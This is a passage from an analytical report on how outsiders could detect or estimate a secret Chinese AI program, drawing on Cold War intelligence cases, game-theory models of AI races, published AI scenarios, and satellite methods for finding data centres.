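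Outsiders therefore suspected a violation but had little idea of its size. Satellites could photograph suspicious buildings, but a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon looks much like one that grows it for a vaccine. Western officials also tended to think that germ weapons did not matter. The United States had renounced them in 1969, which gave the impression that they were uncontrollable and of little military use, and nuclear missiles seemed the greater danger. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk deaths, a senior British policy official still called the biological threat nebulous.

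Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), corrected Western estimates of the program's size after he defected in October 1989 during a visit to France. Wright's Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), says he described a network of secret laboratories that employed several thousand scientists and technicians and worked on anthrax, plague, Ebola and other diseases. CounterVortex's blog article *Biopreparat* reports that this made the program ten times bigger than Western experts had thought. It is unclear whether that figure refers to staff, sites or output, but other accounts agree that Western experts had greatly underestimated the program.

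Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to let their experts in. The experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Although their hosts had removed much of the evidence, they still saw test chambers that a vaccine maker would have little use for. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States. Alibek had a defector's reasons to make his story dramatic, but he had overseen many institutes, and his account largely agreed with that of Pasechnik, who had run one.

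Several thousand people had kept this secret for about 15 years. That weakens the argument that a large AI program would inevitably leak, at least in a country that controls who may leave. Pasechnik could defect because his superiors had let him travel to Paris. Under China's reported travel controls, an AI researcher with comparable knowledge might never get that chance.

### Chinese supercomputers and the TOP500

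The TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful computers twice a year since 1993. Taking part is voluntary. Owners run a standard benchmark, which times how fast their computer solves a very large set of equations, and submit the result. The fastest computers now exceed one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, and are called exascale systems.

In late October 2021, The Next Platform reported that two Chinese supercomputers had reached exascale, or a quintillion calculations per second, in March, before any other country's. One of them, OceanLight in Wuxi, reportedly sustained 1.05 exaflops. Neither appeared in the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, but their users described scientific calculations run on them in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. The American computer Frontier became the first officially recorded exascale system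 when it entered the ranking in 2022.

Sources differ by up to six years on when China withdrew its supercomputers from public view. insideHPC (2025) gives 2017, Jon Peddie Research (2026) gives 2019, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives about 2021, and The Standard (2026) gives 2023. Most likely, the withdrawal was gradual, and the fastest computers disappeared from view before the ordinary ones. China also left its exascale machines off its own list of the country's top 100 systems, so the secrecy applied within China too.

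The motive seems to have been fear of American sanctions. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted to submit. In April 2021, a month after the two benchmark runs, Washington restricted trade with the laboratories and suppliers behind the machines. Another possible motive comes from The Next Platform's sources, who suspected that Beijing did not want to announce a record that Frontier would soon break.

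Specialists had some knowledge of China's supercomputers despite the missing entries. After a workshop in Beijing in 2023, Dongarra said that China might have three exascale computers running, more than any other country, and that researchers had a general idea of their design from published papers. Ling adds in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that Chinese scientists seemed proud of the machines. Asia Financial reports that a year later Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that China had computers faster than the leading American ones.

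Someone who relied on the Top500 ranking alone would have seen China decline. Chik's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* noted that China still had more listed systems than any other country in 2022. In November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 with LineShine, a computer in Shenzhen built entirely from conventional processors. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops. Jon Peddie Research had earlier warned that the developers' target of 2 exaflops was an unverified claim, but the official result exceeded it by about 10 percent. This supports Dongarra's view that Chinese engineers can build such machines, but it does not confirm the speeds of the older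 ones. Fortune (2026) counts LineShine as China's only publicly verified exascale computer.

Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition, but not by the computer's speed. Tom's Hardware suggests that Beijing could safely disclose the machine because its parts are Chinese, so Washington has no foreign supply to cut off. Even so, the developers have not named the main chip's designer or the factory that made it. Outsiders have a well-documented result for a computer that China wanted to show, but it tells them little about the computers China still keeps secret.

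The ranking would be a poor guide to AI even if every country took part. LineShine came fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work, at 7.92 exaflops. That equals roughly 8,000 H100s at full speed, or 20,000 at 40 percent of full speed. Large AI companies train on many more. Most of the American cloud companies that own the biggest AI clusters do not enter the ranking, and Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California said LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

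### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

Manufacturers make the most advanced chips by printing patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that do this, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Many Western officials assumed that the engineering was too difficult for China to copy soon. They had some reason to, since ASML had needed about two decades and a network of specialised suppliers. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need many years to build such machines.

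In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine with help from engineers who had worked for Western firms. According to Asia Times, they finished it in early 2025, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

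China's project to build EUV chipmaking machines resembles the hard case for AI because it is both mobilized and secret. According to Reuters text reproduced by SemiWiki, Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers. China had announced its goal of self-sufficiency in chips, and only the EUV project was secret. The chip strategy falls under the Central Science and Technology Commission, the party body that also oversees AI. Gadgetbyte Nepal's *China's Secret Push to Build Its Own EUV Chip Machines* relays a report that many engineers worked in small teams, with limited use of phones and little knowledge of other teams' work.

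Modern China can probably hide a large technical project for several years. But the evidence for this rests on unnamed sources, and the authorities did not respond to Reuters. A later Reuters story on Euronext's site said that production was still years away, but it repeated Reuters' own reporting and did not independently confirm it. The evidence shows only that the public estimate was out of date, and American intelligence might have known about the machine all along.

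Insiders corrected that estimate within a year of the machine's completion, much faster than Pasechnik corrected the one on Biopreparat. But the correction brought a new risk of exaggeration. The prototype has not made a chip, so it cannot have changed very much yet, but the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, called it a structural shift in the global balance of technological power. Analysts made a similar mistake in the 1950s when they inferred from successful rocket tests that hundreds of missiles had been deployed. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to hear that a secret laboratory had trained one impressive model and to assume that the Chinese military was already using it.

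### Journals, a test tower and missile silos

Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library to see how foreigners had responded to his work. He found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers. But he could not learn from the journals how far the Americans had got. His letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on how to build a bomb.

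American analysts only partly anticipated China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964. Satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and that August analysts estimated that it could be ready in about two months, which was almost exactly right. Yet they thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely, because they believed that China did not have enough plutonium. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless announced that a test might come soon. When American scientists analysed the fallout, they found that the bomb had used enriched uranium. The Americans had photographed China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou but wrongly believed that it could not yet make bomb-grade material.

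In the summer of 2021, researchers found three fields of missile silos under construction in northern and western China. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute in California found the first, with about 120 silos, in commercial satellite pictures. They recognised it by the covers over the holes, which were spaced a few kilometres apart. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists soon found a second field, and an American military research institute found a third. In the 1960s only a superpower could have made such a discovery. But the pictures did not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, so outsiders could only estimate the number of new weapons.

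### How the errors compare

Americans overestimated Soviet missiles and underestimated Soviet germ weapons, so planners cannot correct for secrecy by always adding a safety margin. Analysts may have made both errors partly because they took their own country as the model. They expected Moscow to deploy the rocket it was testing, and they doubted that Moscow would spend heavily on weapons that Washington had given up.

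According to a Foreign Policy essay, which Minval retells in Russian, American thinking about AI shows the same habit, because Washington assumes that Beijing is also racing to AGI. Most of the public evidence suggests that Beijing cares more about using AI widely. Biopreparat is a good reason not to rely completely on that evidence, since it shows that a government can secretly pursue something its rivals consider pointless.

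The four main cases also differ in how long outsiders stayed wrong.

| Program | Outside estimate | What corrected it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs | Much too high | Satellite photographs, supported by a spy | About 4 years |
| Biopreparat | Much too low | Defectors | About 15 years from its founding |
| Chinese exascale computers | Too low in the ranking; specialists knew better | Leaks and research papers | About 7 months for their existence; speeds still unverified |
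| EUV prototype | Too low, if Reuters' sources are right | Insiders who spoke to reporters | Under a year from completion |

Even the shorter delays would matter in AI. The missile estimate took four years to correct. If an estimate of China's secret models took as long, the error would last six times the 8-month lag that CAISI measured for V4 Pro.

Satellites eventually found the missile complexes, the test site and the silos, which were outdoors and hard to mistake for anything else. People revealed Biopreparat and the lithography machine in Shenzhen. The machine is enormous but stands inside a building in an industrial city, so size alone does not determine what satellites can find. AI data centres fall between these cases, because analysts can search for their power and cooling equipment but cannot watch the chips at work.

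Silence was a useful signal in two of these cases, but the reasons for it differed. The physicists of the 1940s stopped publishing because they were working on a weapon. The Chinese supercomputer centres stopped submitting results mainly to avoid sanctions, and they kept publishing scientific papers. If a Chinese AI laboratory went quiet, an analyst could reasonably conclude that somebody wanted to hide something. The analyst would need other evidence to find out what, like the evidence Dongarra got from the Gordon Bell papers and his Chinese colleagues.

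Seven cases are too few to estimate outside analysts' success rate, and they are not a fair sample. People write histories of spectacular failures, while estimates that were roughly right attract little attention and may remain classified, so analysts look worse than they are. But histories also leave out programs that nobody has discovered, which makes analysts look better, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

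The older cases probably also make detection look easier than it would be for AI. Missiles need launchers, and a germ weapons program needs laboratories and places to test. An AI program needs a lot of equipment for training, but its product is a file. Heron, the imaginary Beijing model with 3 trillion parameters, would fit on a single hard drive, since it would take up about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Someone could drive a copy to another site, and satellite pictures of the data centre where Heron trained would look the same afterwards.

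## Formal models and scenarios of racing against a hidden rival

A government that cannot find Heron, or even tell whether it exists, still has to decide how fast to build its own models. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why secrecy can lead that government to hurry.

### When sprinting pays

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and a sprint. Restraint means developing AI at a pace that leaves time for safety work, and a sprint means putting everything into being first. The table gives the results for the United States in arbitrary points, and China's results mirror them.

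| | China restrains | China sprints |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 0 | −10 |
| United States sprints | −1 | −6 |

A country that sprints alone loses a point because it wastes money and takes risks for nothing. If both countries sprint, both cut corners, and the result is far worse. A country does worst if it holds back while its rival sprints. If each were sure the other would hold back, neither would want to sprint.

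Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's eyes, that China sprints. On average, restraint then scores −10*p*, and sprinting scores

−1 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = −1 − 5*p*.

Sprinting is the better choice when −1 − 5*p* is greater than −10*p*, which is true whenever *p* is above 20 percent.

If Washington can see enough of China's work to put the probability at 5 percent, restraint scores −0.5 and sprinting −1.25, so Washington holds back. If the work is closed and Washington puts the probability at 30 percent, restraint scores −3 and sprinting −2.5, so it sprints.

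China's real plans could be the same in both cases. If Washington initially puts the chance of a sprint at 30 percent and then sees no traces of one, its new estimate depends on how likely it was to notice a sprint. The estimate falls to about 5 percent if that chance was 88 percent, falls to just below the 20 percent threshold if it was 42 percent, and stays at 30 percent if it was zero.

Beijing can make the same calculation. If it realises that its secrecy has pushed Washington past the threshold, it should expect the United States to sprint and do the same. Both countries then score −6, though both would have preferred to hold back.

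The threshold equals the loss from a needless sprint divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from sprinting when the rival sprints too. Here the loss is 1 point and the gain is 4 points (the difference between −10 and −6). Someone who thinks a needless sprint would lose 3 points should wait until *p* passes 43 percent. Someone who thinks losing to China would score −26 should sprint once *p* passes about 5 percent. People who agree about how likely a secret Chinese program is can therefore still disagree about whether to sprint.

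### Precautions that look like preparations

Each side also learns from the other's precautions. A government that moves AI researchers to a guarded site may be preparing to sprint, or it may only fear spies. Suppose a sprinting state would take such a step 90 percent of the time and a restrained one 40 percent of the time. Each step the rival observes then multiplies its estimate of the odds of a sprint by 90/40, or 2.25.

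Suppose the United States and China each start with a 5 percent estimate that the other is secretly racing. Washington moves its best laboratory to a secure site, and Beijing's estimate rises to 11 percent. Beijing responds by classifying its own best models, which raises Washington's estimate to 11 percent as well. Washington then forbids its researchers to publish, and Beijing's estimate rises to 21 percent, above the threshold at which it sprints. China starts sprinting even though all three steps were precautions and neither government wanted a race.

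This calculation treats each precaution as independent evidence. An analyst in Beijing who understood that Washington was only reacting to Chinese secrecy should raise the estimate by less. A precaution is also weaker evidence if a restrained state would probably take it too. If such a state would take a step 80 percent of the time, the odds rise by only an eighth, and 14 such steps would be needed to raise an estimate from 5 percent to above 20 percent.

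AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the same problem without the math. It says that hedging one country considers reasonable looks like aggression to another, and that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders judge uncertainty differently even inside one government. A precaution that Chinese scientists found harmless could therefore alarm Chinese generals.

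### Planning for the worst case

The calculation so far weighs each outcome by its probability. A worst-case planner ignores probabilities and compares the worst outcome of each choice. That is −10 for restraint and −6 for a sprint, so the planner sprints. The planner would do the same whether the chance of a Chinese sprint were 30 percent or 1 percent, as long as the evidence did not rule it out. At 1 percent, though, restraint has the better average score, at −0.1 compared with −1.05 for sprinting.

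This rule is defensible when nobody trusts the probabilities. A closed program gives analysts little reason to prefer an estimate of 5 percent to one of 30 percent, and the range of their estimates of the capability lag widens with each month they have no new model to test. A lasting defeat would also leave the planner no chance to correct the mistake. But under this rule, a rival can reassure the planner only by proving that it has no secret program, which is nearly impossible. If both governments follow the rule, they race even if both are peaceful.

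The rule's recommendation also depends on which disaster the planner considers worst. Suppose that if both countries sprint, both would probably lose control of their AI systems, and the planner scores that outcome −12. Sprinting now has the worse worst case, so the same cautious planner holds back. Under those payoffs, restraint is the better choice at every value of *p*. People who fear China and people who fear the technology disagree partly about whether that score should be above or below −10.

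### A model in which ignorance is safer

The worked game suggests that openness prevents races, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other. The paper assumes a race is already under way and examines how much safety the teams give up to win.

In their model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

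A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners. The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

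Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. The table applies their formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster in percent.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |

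Learning a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous if the teams are close and safer if they are far apart. For example, when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1, a team with a capability of 1.6 that knows only its own capability is probably ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.4, it drops to 0.2 because its lead is narrow. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.4, it can choose full safety without losing its lead.

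When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks if its rival is close behind. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are evenly matched, so secrecy looks better further down the table. Openness is safer when there is less enmity and more to gain from cutting corners, as in the fourth row.

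The risk also depends on the number of teams. With enmity at 1 and *µ* at 2, five teams that know each other's capabilities face a 67 percent risk of disaster, against 42 percent for two. A mobilized program that merged China's laboratories would therefore remove one source of danger. Armstrong and colleagues qualify their case for secrecy, suggesting more sharing when skill counts for little and enmity is low, and warning in a footnote that secrecy can damage the trust that an agreement needs.

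### A model that adds luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that research depends partly on luck. They keep two states, the same choice between safety and speed, and the same idea of enmity, but they let the weaker performer win some of the time. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability

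1 / (1 + e^−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)).

Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether secrecy helps. When *m* is low, the race is safer if both sides know each other's capabilities, but when *m* is high and enmity is strong, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at *m* = 6.

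They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close together | One side far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a wider race, because its rivals did not know how advanced its program was. This is weak evidence that secrecy would prevent a race in AI, because few people outside South Africa were following its bomb-makers, while programmers all over the world would notice if DeepSeek stopped publishing.

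The missile race seems to fit better, but only in part. Uncertainty may have helped start the buildup, since Americans who wrongly believed they were behind hurried to build more. It cannot explain why the buildup continued, because most of it came after the mistake was corrected. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it discovered that the Soviets had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

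Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, has argued that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear. Good news about a hidden rival may arrive too late to stop a program that already has a budget, a staff and political backers.

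### How far the models fit a closed Chinese program

Both models assume equal secrecy on both sides. A closed Chinese program would more likely face an American one that Beijing could partly see. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of what a national American effort would need, found that the supply chain for American AI infrastructure was highly exposed to foreign espionage and relied on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre parts. If an American project leaked while a Chinese one did not, no column in the 2013 table would describe the situation.

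If Beijing sees what Washington does before making its own choice in the worked game, the payoffs above would lead it to match restraint with restraint and a sprint with a sprint. Knowing this, Washington would expect a payoff of 0 from restraint and −6 from a sprint, so it should hold back even though it cannot see into China. The argument fails if Washington suspects that Beijing would rather win alone than have both sides hold back. American officials would then need evidence of Chinese intent, which no test of a model can give them.

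The models also assume that each state knows the range of its rival's possible capabilities and how likely each level is. American analysts in the 1950s did not know these probabilities, and analysts facing a classified AI program would not know them either. States in these models also cannot spy, reveal their progress or negotiate. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest voluntary disclosure, espionage and agreements as subjects for later work.

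It is unclear whether AI is a decisive race in their sense. Researchers can often predict how much a model will improve when trained with more computing power, which suggests a high *m*, but a new method could still overturn a lead in computing, which suggests a low one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect early research in a new field to be less decisive and the last stage of a race to be more so. If they are right, openness would do the most good now, and secrecy would reduce the danger, if at all, only near the end of the race.

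Multiplying the chance of a race by the chance of disaster during one combines their question with that of the worked game. With enmity at 1 and *µ* at 2, the 2013 table gives a risk of 42 percent in an open race and 33 percent in a secret one. If openness kept the chance of a race at 20 percent and secrecy raised it to 60, the total risk would be about 8 percent with openness and 20 percent with secrecy. Secrecy would be safer overall only if it kept the chance of a race below about 25 percent. These chances of a race are invented, and the calculation ignores accidents outside races. The calculation also matters much less if a race is certain, as people who watch the companies compete may reasonably think.

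In formal models, both sides also spend less on safety when the losing state's experiments can cause a disaster too, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. That condition seems likely to hold in AI, since a laboratory that comes second can still lose control of a model. A state in these models also becomes less careful when it believes its rival cares little about accidents. Foreigners who knew nothing about the safety work in a classified laboratory could easily assume that there was none.

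*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of when states use risky technologies, offers some reassurance about a weaker rival. In its model, a state that is behind and not very capable does not use a dangerous technology before it catches up with the leader. Outsiders could take comfort from this only if they knew how far behind China was.

### Two scenarios and a plan for deterrence

Scenarios include the companies, chips, spies and politicians that formal models leave out. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

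In the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is six months behind the best American company. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. Over the next year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent and share their methods and data. China builds a secure zone for them at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant, and sends more than 80 percent of its new chips there. The collective controls almost half of China's AI computing power, or about 6 percent of the world total. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the Americans' best model, and both sides become more convinced that they are in an arms race.

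A scenario like this can show how one step might lead to another and which assumptions it needs, but not how likely the whole sequence is. If a scenario needs six events in a row, and each has a 70 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 12 percent chance. Adding vivid details makes a scenario feel more probable but actually makes it less probable. The AI Futures Project called its own forecast much less certain after 2026 and thought events could unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

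Readers can at least check a dated scenario against events. By late 2026 the Chinese state had bought into DeepSeek and Moonshot, but no public evidence showed that their researchers had been merged or that a secure AI zone existed at Tianwan. The scenario's six-month lag for China was close to several measurements. On the public record, the scenario was therefore more accurate about China's capability than about its politics.

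In the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the scenario's release on 9 July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list.

In one branch, a country signs the agreement but keeps a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research. The covert project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world total, or the equivalent of 0.5 percent of what is used for AI research. AI Futures Project argues that the covert project would advance slowly, because computing power drives much of the progress in AI.

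Half a million H100-equivalents would still be a lot by the standards of 2026. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 80 times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs so far. The project looks small only because everyone else's computing has grown so much. If a treaty instead cut the world's AI computing to 5 million H100-equivalents, the same hidden chips would make up a tenth of it, so a covert project of a given size threatens a strict agreement more than a loose one.

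Better methods would also help the covert team. If it found or stole techniques that made its chips ten times as productive, and nobody else had them, its chips would do the work of 5 million. AI Futures Project treats such leaks as an open question, and its plan relies on more computing power rather than better algorithms partly to limit them. One reader of the scenario worried that both governments might eventually learn of a very efficient method. Each could then run powerful systems in secret, and the agreement would last only if each feared the technology enough to hold back without being monitored.

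Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, argued that China would benefit from cheating even if the hidden work achieved little, because the agreement would slow the Americans down. The reader therefore thought that a covert Chinese project was much more likely than the 10 percent under discussion. But the reader overlooked that China's open laboratories would also have to slow down. If China were behind when it signed, the agreement could keep it behind. Beijing would have the most reason to cheat if it expected the Americans to keep their promise and its own secret team to make a breakthrough.

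The group does not claim that such an agreement is likely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual contributors gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance, and that their analysis put the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48 percent, or about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. That is a fair objection to the politics, but it does not affect the calculation about covert computing, which would matter for any agreement.

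Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. This threat, they say, would deter any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

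This kind of deterrence needs each side to see roughly how far the other has progressed. Suppose a state would gain 10 points from a secret sprint that succeeded and lose 5 if its rivals discovered and wrecked it. The sprint is worth attempting unless the chance of discovery is above two thirds. If success were worth 50 points, that threshold would rise to about 91 percent. Deterrence would therefore be weakest against a government that believed superintelligence was worth almost any risk.

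Secrecy could also lead a state to bomb a building that contained nothing important, because it feared missing the last safe moment to strike. Failing to notice a rival's superintelligence might leave a country unable to retaliate, whereas under nuclear deterrence a country that missed a new missile could usually still retaliate after an attack.

### An American crash program

Policy proposals contain the same reasoning about hidden rivals, usually without stating the odds. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of others.

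In the terms of the worked game, the commission proposed that the United States sprint. If Congress funded such a program, Beijing would know that Washington was sprinting, and with the payoffs above it would sprint too. The recommendation therefore makes sense only if the commission thought China was more than 20 percent likely to sprint anyway, or if it saw the payoffs differently. It might have believed, for example, that the United States would win a race so clearly that Americans would do well even if both countries sprinted.

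ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. It describes Chinese work on AGI as a bottom-up movement that scientists started under a shortage of computing power and that only gradually gained influence among top officials, which is very different from a Manhattan Project. But such a movement could still end in a state program, and the Jamestown Foundation describes AGI as already a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning.

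### The construction site near Beijing

The best-known guess about where China might hide an AGI program is a military construction site about 30 kilometres southwest of Beijing. Work began there in mid-2024 on about 1,500 acres, and satellite images showed at least 100 cranes, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Asia Times. Military experts expect the site to contain fortified bunkers where Chinese leaders could shelter in a war. According to The Tribune, Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US satellite imagery agency, saw signs of several linked underground facilities but said he needed more data.

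Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council (not Graham Webster of Stanford) mentioned in half a sentence of *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) that China might be considering the site for a huge AGI data centre. In a separate post, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, he argued that a command centre would justify heavy security and that underground halls would be hidden from satellites. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. The site also has room for a single large campus, which suits AI training because chips that are far apart lose time exchanging data.

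Webster said he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there and was not a specialist in looking for it. He added that a government with a covert program would try to hide the evidence. He is right, but this means that finding none barely counts against his idea.

The features he lists are weak evidence that the site hides an AI campus, because a wartime headquarters would have most of them too. Suppose 90 percent of sites hiding an AI campus and 80 percent of ordinary command centres would look like this one. Someone who had put the chance of a hidden campus at 2 percent should then raise it to only about 2.2 percent. A new power line far too large for a headquarters would be much stronger evidence.

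Critics say this kind of inference can start the race that officials fear, because an American official who concludes that the site is an AGI laboratory may call for a crash program that Beijing would then feel it had to match. Officials who plan for the worst case are especially likely to act on such guesses, because they consider an unproved possibility enough to justify a sprint.

The counterargument is that the opposite mistake can also do harm. *PLA Daily Translation* (2026), an introduction to a Chinese military essay on AGI and war, warns that the United States risks needless escalation if it overestimates China's ambitions and risks being caught off guard if it underestimates them. Webster makes a similar argument about spending. An all-out American sprint could mean cancelling a new fighter or submarine and wasting hundreds of billions of dollars if AGI did not arrive, but ignoring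 the possibility of AGI could leave the country behind in a technology whose advantages reinforce themselves.

Webster's conclusion is more moderate than his guess about the site. He found little public evidence that the Chinese state regards an AGI breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term, and he advises Washington to plan for a long competition while staying ready to speed up. Staying ready could include preparing to build a giant national AI campus. In the worked game, such a campus is one of the more alarming precautions, because a country planning to sprint would very likely build one and a restrained country probably would not.

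Other precautions send a weaker signal. Almost any government would repair flaws in its hospitals' software before a foreign model found them, so Beijing could learn little about American plans from such repairs. Better intelligence would also improve Washington's average score in the game. At a 30 percent chance of a Chinese sprint, Washington's best choice scores −2.5 on average. If Washington could find out for certain whether China was sprinting before it chose, it would sprint only when China did, and its average would rise to −1.8. Washington could also reassure Beijing by showing it more of the American work, but every site it opened to demonstrate restraint would also expose secrets.

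## Studies of whether hidden computing centres can be found

Foreign governments can photograph the construction site near Beijing from space without China's permission, but they need permission to fly survey aircraft over it, read the power company's records or send an inspector inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) rated three physical ways of finding an AI computing centre: satellites, aircraft and electricity records. Outsiders can also track chip sales, intercept signals and use human sources.

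### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds large data centres. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The chips give off so much heat that rows of cooling units with large fans stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators stand in a line beside the building. A substation connects the data centre to the grid, and although China often puts substations inside plain rectangular buildings, the cables are still visible.

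Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its cooling equipment. They count the units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the power the chips use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. A classified Chinese site would have no public permit to check such an estimate against.

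A computing centre takes months to build, and satellites can record the work. The European satellite Sentinel-2 takes coarse images, but often enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and the images are free. If a building looks suspicious in 2027, analysts can go back through older images to see how it went up. They would learn less if the state had put the chips in an existing factory.

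Infrared images can help show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. But they think satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from one that does other computing.

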